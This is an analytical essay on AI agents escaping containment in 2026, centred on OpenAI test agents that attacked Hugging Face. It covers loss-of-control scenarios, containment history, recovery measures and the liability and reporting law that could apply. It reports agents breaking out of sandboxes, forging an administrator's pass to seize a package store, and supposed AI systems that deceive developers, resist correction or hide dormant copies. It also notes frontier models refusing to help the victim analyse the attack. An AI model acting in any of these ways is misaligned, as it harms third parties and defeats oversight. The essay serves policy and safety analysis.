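The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much people can learn from small failures. The events of 2026 fit Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that mild failures come first. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that but still argue that a remedy tested on a weak system may not contain a strong one. Small failures seem to reveal a good deal about carelessness, such as sharing one password among many test runs, but they reveal much less about what a model would do if it could defeat the people in charge, because no model has been in that position.

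In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with the normal-technology view that AI will affect jobs slowly. But he considers its risks abnormal because new abilities can surprise even its developers.

History looks more encouraging, but only in part. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* lists great upheavals from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and concludes that institutions absorbed every one. But the list includes the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. Humanity recovered from the Columbian Exchange, but many of the societies it struck, including the Aztec and Inca states, did not. Such a list also cannot include a disaster that left no survivors to record it.

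### What would make a failure permanent?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse. An AI failure could become impossible to reverse if hidden copies of the AI exist, if society depends on it, or if it can resist correction.

Finding nearly all the copies of an escaped model may not be enough. If there were 10,000 copies and investigators had a 99.9% chance of finding each one, they would miss ten on average. Gruetzemacher warns that copies could lie dormant during emergency measures and restart when people relax them. He therefore wants the threat removed before anyone reconnects the systems, but the people in charge would have to decide when they had searched enough. Some missed copies might never run, since a large model needs hardware that few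 machines have.

Dependence can make a failure permanent even if no AI system escapes containment. Gruetzemacher describes people who rely on AI for so long that they lose essential skills, or can no longer agree to switch it off. A hospital that replaced its pharmacists with software could return to the old system in the first week. Ten years later, there might be nobody left who knew how to check the doses. The hospital would still be able to shut the software down, but doing so would endanger patients.

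An AI able to resist correction might block changes to its own code or mislead the people making them. To do so, it would need both great skill and a reason to keep going after its task was over. The agents of 2026 showed little sign of such a reason, and they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs.

Society could probably recover from any one of these conditions alone. Hidden copies of a weak model would be a nuisance, much as the Conficker worm was for a decade. People could retrain pharmacists while an obedient system kept working, and they could unplug a resistant system that ran in one building and did nothing essential. The worst case is an AI that resists correction, has copies in unknown places and runs services that people cannot do without. Companies are already working towards the last condition because they want customers to rely on their products.

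### Has anyone contained a technology for long?

Permanent failures would matter less if only a few careful organisations could build dangerous systems. Suleyman argued in *The Coming Wave* that no general-purpose technology has been contained for long, because useful inventions get cheaper and people copy them, though he still thinks governments have to try to contain them. Nuclear and biological weapons are the obvious counterexamples.

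In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them. But the treaty has also had serious failures. North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and a Pakistani network secretly sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

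The ban on biological weapons has a weaker record. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. Yet no country has openly fought a war with such weapons since. Terrorists have also struggled to use them. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and killed nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

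*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that both kinds of weapon have stayed in the hands of a few states in large part because of technical, financial and logistical barriers, which have worked together with non-proliferation policy. These barriers help with enforcing a treaty because they make it difficult to break.

In both cases governments restricted the weapons while the general technologies spread, so neither case refutes Suleyman. About thirty countries run nuclear power plants, and laboratories almost everywhere can edit genes. But both cases suggest that governments can restrict a dangerous use for decades, especially when it requires a scarce ingredient.

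The scarce ingredient for AI would be advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that controlling chips would work the way controlling uranium does, and argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that real enforcement would require licences for models and perhaps limits on published research. They recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software and put a programmer under criminal investigation for releasing some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, and the restrictions eventually fell. A finished model is as easy to copy as that code, but training a new frontier model still takes large numbers of chips that only a few companies can make.

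### A lead of a few months

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 3 to 12 months. Even if it is a full year, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, by about July 2027.

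One laboratory's containment protects society less if other groups can soon run equally capable models. Suppose OpenAI built a perfect sandbox, but a year later 1,000 groups were running a downloaded model of the same ability. If each group had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an agent loose by mistake, there would be about one accidental escape a year, however well OpenAI contained its own agents. Some groups would also let agents loose on purpose.

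The security expert Bruce Schneier concludes in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that attempts at control, such as export controls, compulsory off switches and a pause in research, are futile. He estimates that any American lead is now only a few months, because Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rivals American models. He would rather give defenders the best models available. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, American frontier models refused to help because of their limits on hacking, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

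Schneier is right that those limits hurt the victim, but "futile" goes too far. If defenders have the better model for a few months, they can find and repair many flaws before attackers get an equally good one. An off switch won't stop a criminal who runs a model at home, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a company in that position would use the switch. Containment also matters most for the strongest models, because they would be the first to cause any harm that needs more skill than earlier models had.

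### How soon could agents take over the internet?

Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote this in September, so the period runs from about March to September 2027.

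Amodei's estimate assumes that agents become much more capable while remaining as misaligned as OpenAI's were in July. Agents are likely to become much more capable, but it is less certain that they will remain as misaligned, since Anthropic's newer models broke out of test sandboxes far less often than Mythos 5 did. Taking over the entire internet would also go far beyond what past botnets have done. American officials described 911 S5, a botnet they dismantled in 2024, as probably the largest ever, and it covered about 19 million internet addresses, well under 1% of the world's connected devices. Amodei gives no probability, and his essay is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

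A takeover of only part of the internet could still be a disaster. An adaptive swarm could work out new attacks, which NotPetya could not, and so could do far more damage than NotPetya did.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They worried that AI research might soon be automated and accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask for a slowdown yet or give a date for any disaster. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their view deserves weight because they can see unreleased models, but it is still a judgement about the future.

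Narayanan shares part of this worry. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that the normal-technology view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. In a September post about Anthropic's figures on automated research, he noted that the highest level of automation still stood at 0%. He expects people to keep doing the parts of research that are hard to specify as tasks, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it gives them chances to intervene. Recursive self-improvement could remove those chances, so he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

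Amodei has moved towards the same target. His proposals of late November include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this doesn't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. The short open-weight lag supports the case for an agreement. If the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, a year-long American slowdown would put the United States behind China.

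### What recovery would take

People have to notice a failure before they can respond to it, and detection has been the weakest part of the response so far. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after Hugging Face made it public. Azhar (2026) reports in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that OpenAI has identified six more incidents. Computer security has had a permanent emergency response team since the Morris worm, but a team like this can act only on what companies report or victims notice. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his plan, although none of his emergency measures can begin without it.

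Somebody also needs the authority and the means to shut systems down. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those on American stock exchanges, which stop all trading for 15 minutes when prices fall by 7%. They work because the halt is short and everyone has agreed to the rule in advance. For an AI that resists, he proposes that officials escalate in steps, perhaps isolating the affected machines first, then disconnecting networks and data centres, and finally cutting the electricity. He accepts that the last step could itself be catastrophic and would reserve it for threats to human existence.

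Leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that might kill people, so recovery also depends on services that can run without the system. The shipping company Maersk had to work without its network in 2017, when NotPetya destroyed the servers that controlled access to it. One copy of the data survived by luck, because a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline before the attack. While Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, staff who still knew how to do the work took bookings by hand and kept most of the cargo moving.

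Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food, medicine and electricity supplies for such a shutdown. He also wants barriers that don't depend on outwitting the AI, such as physical switches at power stations that only people can operate. He calls resilience politically tractable, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe how little governments have done, which suggests that it is easier to win support for resilience than funding. He also hopes that good preparations would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but this is even more speculative because nobody knows whether threats of any kind deter AI systems.

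### Present systems and more capable ones

An escape by one of today's agents is not a new kind of danger if the test is whether society can recover. In every known incident, the developer could end the run, the weights stayed where they were, and the victims could replace their passwords and rebuild their machines. Even a self-copying agent built on a small open-weight model would need suitable hardware, and defenders could look for it on such hardware. Some harm would last, because leaked data can't be made secret again, but people could stop the attack and prepare for the next one.

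Developers cannot recall model weights they have already released openly, but for now defenders can probably repair most of the damage that copies of these models can do. A single release could change that, and the developer might learn only afterwards that the model was more dangerous than its tests had indicated.

More capable systems could meet the recovery test, but only if they combined three conditions that are separate today. They would need enough skill to resist correction, copies that nobody can find, and services that people cannot stop using. No evidence from 2026 shows that this will happen, and Amodei's timetable for a takeover of the internet looks too short. But a small chance of a permanent failure is a reason to prepare in advance. Dependence is the easiest condition to check. Hospitals already test their generators by deliberately cutting the mains supply, and they could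 test their dependence on AI by switching off their AI systems for a day.

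## Does the law treat an escaped AI as a new kind of danger?

Recovery also involves deciding who pays for the damage. Courts faced this question with escaping water, animals and explosives long before computers existed, and in some cases they make the keeper pay even if nobody was careless.

### Keeping it in at your peril

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a Lancashire mill owner liable for water that escaped from his reservoir, even though he had not been negligent. John Rylands had hired contractors in 1860 to build the reservoir near Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. They found disused mine shafts and did not seal them properly, so when the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded the mine. Rylands had hired competent people and knew nothing about the shafts, but Fletcher still won. The Lords approved Justice Colin Blackburn's rule, from the court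 below, that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later judges took to mean extraordinary ones.

Lawyers call this strict liability. The victim only has to show that the thing escaped and caused the harm. In a negligence case, the victim would also have to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.

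The common law has similar rules for animals. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable for injuries the tiger causes, but a dog's owner was traditionally liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous. For wild animals, liability depends more on the species than on the individual animal. In 1957 an English judge accepted that a particular circus elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. He still made the circus pay, because the elephant had gone after a barking dog and knocked over a booth, injuring a woman inside.

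If courts treated AI models like tigers, a developer would be liable for harm caused by a model even if it had never misbehaved before. The rule for dogs, which makes owners liable if they knew the animal was dangerous, would be enough to hold OpenAI liable for the July attack, because the company already knew that agents had taken over its package store.

### Is testing a hacking model abnormally dangerous?

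American courts also apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Many courts use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, and no single factor decides the matter. When applied to testing a frontier model that can attack computers, some factors fit better than others.

**A high degree of risk to people, land or belongings.** Only a small share of runs in Anthropic's tests involved a break-in, but a court would probably consider the whole testing programme, which may include tens of thousands of runs. Stolen data fits this description less well, because it is neither an injury nor clearly damage to property. In 2003 California's Supreme Court found no trespass to Intel's computers when a former employee sent mass emails that neither damaged nor slowed them.

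No known incident has done great harm, so a court judging whether great harm is likely would have to rely on forecasts, including the companies' own.

**A risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate.** This factor fits the July attack worst. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented such a leak and negligence law already gave people a reason to be careful. If Khlaaf is right that basic engineering would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, the same reasoning counts against strict liability there. This factor is very close to the methods test, and AI would come closer to meeting both if agents began escaping from well-built sandboxes.

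Courts are more likely to apply strict liability to an activity that is **not in common use**. Testing frontier models fits this description well for now, because only a few companies do it. But *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares every organisation that gives agents passwords and network access to the operator of a small chemical plant. If giving agents this access becomes as common as driving, this factor will count against strict liability. Cars kill far more people than blasting does, but driving is too common to count as abnormal.

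The law considers whether a dangerous activity is carried out in an unsuitable place. Blasting, for example, is less objectionable in a desert than in a city. For AI, the network connection matters more than the physical location, so a sandbox with a route to the internet is arguably as unsuitable as a city is for blasting.

**Danger that outweighs the activity's value.** Tests of hacking ability show developers and governments what a model can do, and the same ability helps people repair software. A judge could easily decide that the tests are worth the danger, even if connecting them to the internet is not.

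A victim of the July attack would probably lose an argument for strict liability, mainly because more care would have reduced the risk, but would have a strong case that OpenAI was negligent, since the company had been warned. Recovering money could still be difficult because American courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Hugging Face may never sue. Klonick reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI's team and called the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing".

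Criminal law fits less well, because the main American hacking statute applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, did call the attack a "crime" in a post that Booth quotes.

### Why nuclear power got its own rules

In 1957 the US Congress decided that ordinary liability would not work for nuclear power. A government study that year estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers offered only $60 million in coverage per plant. Victims could not have collected billions from a bankrupt electricity company, and manufacturers did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them.

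Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator had to buy $60 million of insurance. The government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody had to pay beyond that total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that every reactor operator in the country must pay into if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. The insurance and the pool now come to about $16 billion. After a serious enough accident, operators also give up their main legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island.

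Congress gave nuclear power special treatment because the possible losses were enormous and insurers had no accident record on which to base premiums. How radiation injures people had little to do with the decision. The same argument can now be made for AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in November against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

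A shared pool would give AI companies a financial reason to watch one another's sandboxes. But a limit on liability is also a subsidy, and nuclear operators accepted licences and inspectors along with it. If legislators copied only the limit, AI developers would get the subsidy without the licences or inspectors.

### What California and New York count as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition, in the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, covers four kinds of event:

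- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes about.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

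The definitions do not explain "loss of control". A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several things, such as evading its developer's control, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

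California's legislators therefore recognised a hazard that acts on its own. But most of their reporting thresholds depend on deaths, injuries and property damage, which a chemical plant could also cause.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also uses the definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute considers it "far from clear" that such laws required anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face.

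Three of the four categories do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. But he spoke before OpenAI published its technical account, and the fourth category, deception, may apply. In June an agent used a forged administrator's pass to take over OpenAI's package store, which was one of the company's controls. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Arguably, the takeover also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, though that is harder to judge.

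The reporting deadline could have mattered as much as the definition of an incident. OpenAI's staff found signs of the takeover on 5 July. If the takeover had counted as an incident, New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before agents got into Hugging Face. California's 15-day limit would have run until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. With a prompt report, officials could have asked why OpenAI was about to resume its hacking tests, though this might not have stopped the attack.

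According to Booth, Bores says that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the first version would also have barred developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

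### The European code

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. It defines the danger as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and self-replication among the possible sources. Developers who sign the code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack or self-exfiltration, within five days of learning of the model's involvement, whether or not anyone has died.

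The July attack would very likely have met that threshold. But the code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, and the main model in the attack had never been on sale. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

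### A kill switch with an exception for tests

Two American congressmen, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft is dated 13 July, so they had not written it in response. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

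The bill's definitions depend much more on what a system does than on how much damage it causes. A system that sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from a monitor would cause a covered incident even if it did no harm. The same is true of a system that pursued a goal its developer did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct would also count if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

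All of this must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which would probably have excluded the July attack. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill limits it to testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not one, but the bill puts no such limit on "other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model.

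| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Would the July attack qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Mostly death, injury or very large losses; also some deception of the developer | 15 days | No, according to a state official, though this is arguable |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | 72 hours | The same, once the law is in force |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, among other incidents | 5 days for a breach | Probably, if the AI Act applies |
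| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Hidden actions, unintended goals and resistance to shutdown, or large losses | 15 days | Probably not |

Even without the exception for tests, a compulsory off switch would have added little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. The government also has a blunter tool in export controls, which Klonick notes it used in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Under the bill, a company could at least appeal to a court.

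The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. As introduced, a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding their own rules on incident reports and audits.

### The lawsuit of 12 November

Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco without waiting for Congress. Their complaint begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents and says that companies then investigated "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of similar events. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, the intrusion into Australian health data, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to read vote counts in Georgia.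 Getting past a paywall is very different from breaking into a company's servers, and grouping all these events under "loss of control" makes them look more alike than they are.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful, including releasing systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. A California appeals court extended that category in 2017, when it upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint decades earlier. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the sale of opioids.

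The plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems research more capable AI by themselves. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the case for such an order much weaker. He objects that the plaintiffs equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, when people fly in aircraft and take medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty.

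Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. If Klonick is right that talk of danger serves as advertising, it also creates a legal risk for them, because a judge may take the warnings literally.

On 13 November, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so no formal reply was due before mid-December. Meta declined to comment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, Florida had asked another judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was also still pending.

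### Do the old categories suffice?

The non-profits describe an unprecedented danger but ask a judge to stop it under laws that were not written for AI. People who think such laws are enough can point out that courts have never needed to know what a tiger intended in order to hold its keeper liable. Courts have also held companies responsible for employees who disobeyed instructions. In 1862 a London bus company had to pay after one of its drivers blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, although the company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses. The AI agents in July also broke their instructions while trying to do their job. The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, but judges could extend the principle to cover AI agents.

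Klonick would keep this approach. She wants clear liability for harm to third parties and security standards for companies' internal tests, which most AI rules do not cover. Neither proposal requires anyone to decide whether a model went rogue.

Mogull stresses that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and no say in the risk. He believes these are the first significant computer accidents to hit an organisation with no connection to whoever caused them, but the Morris worm did that in 1988. The old law also covers harm to strangers, since Fletcher had never agreed to the reservoir that flooded his mine.

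The old law depends on the victim being able to find the keeper. An escaped tiger can be traced to a zoo, but Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it, and two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed an attack. An open-weight model may have thousands of keepers, and a thief who runs a stolen one is unlikely to be insured. Reporting laws would help victims learn of an attack and identify the keeper if the thresholds were low enough to cover a break-in that injures nobody.

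Liability also gives a company too little reason to be careful when the possible harm exceeds everything it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, even under strict liability.
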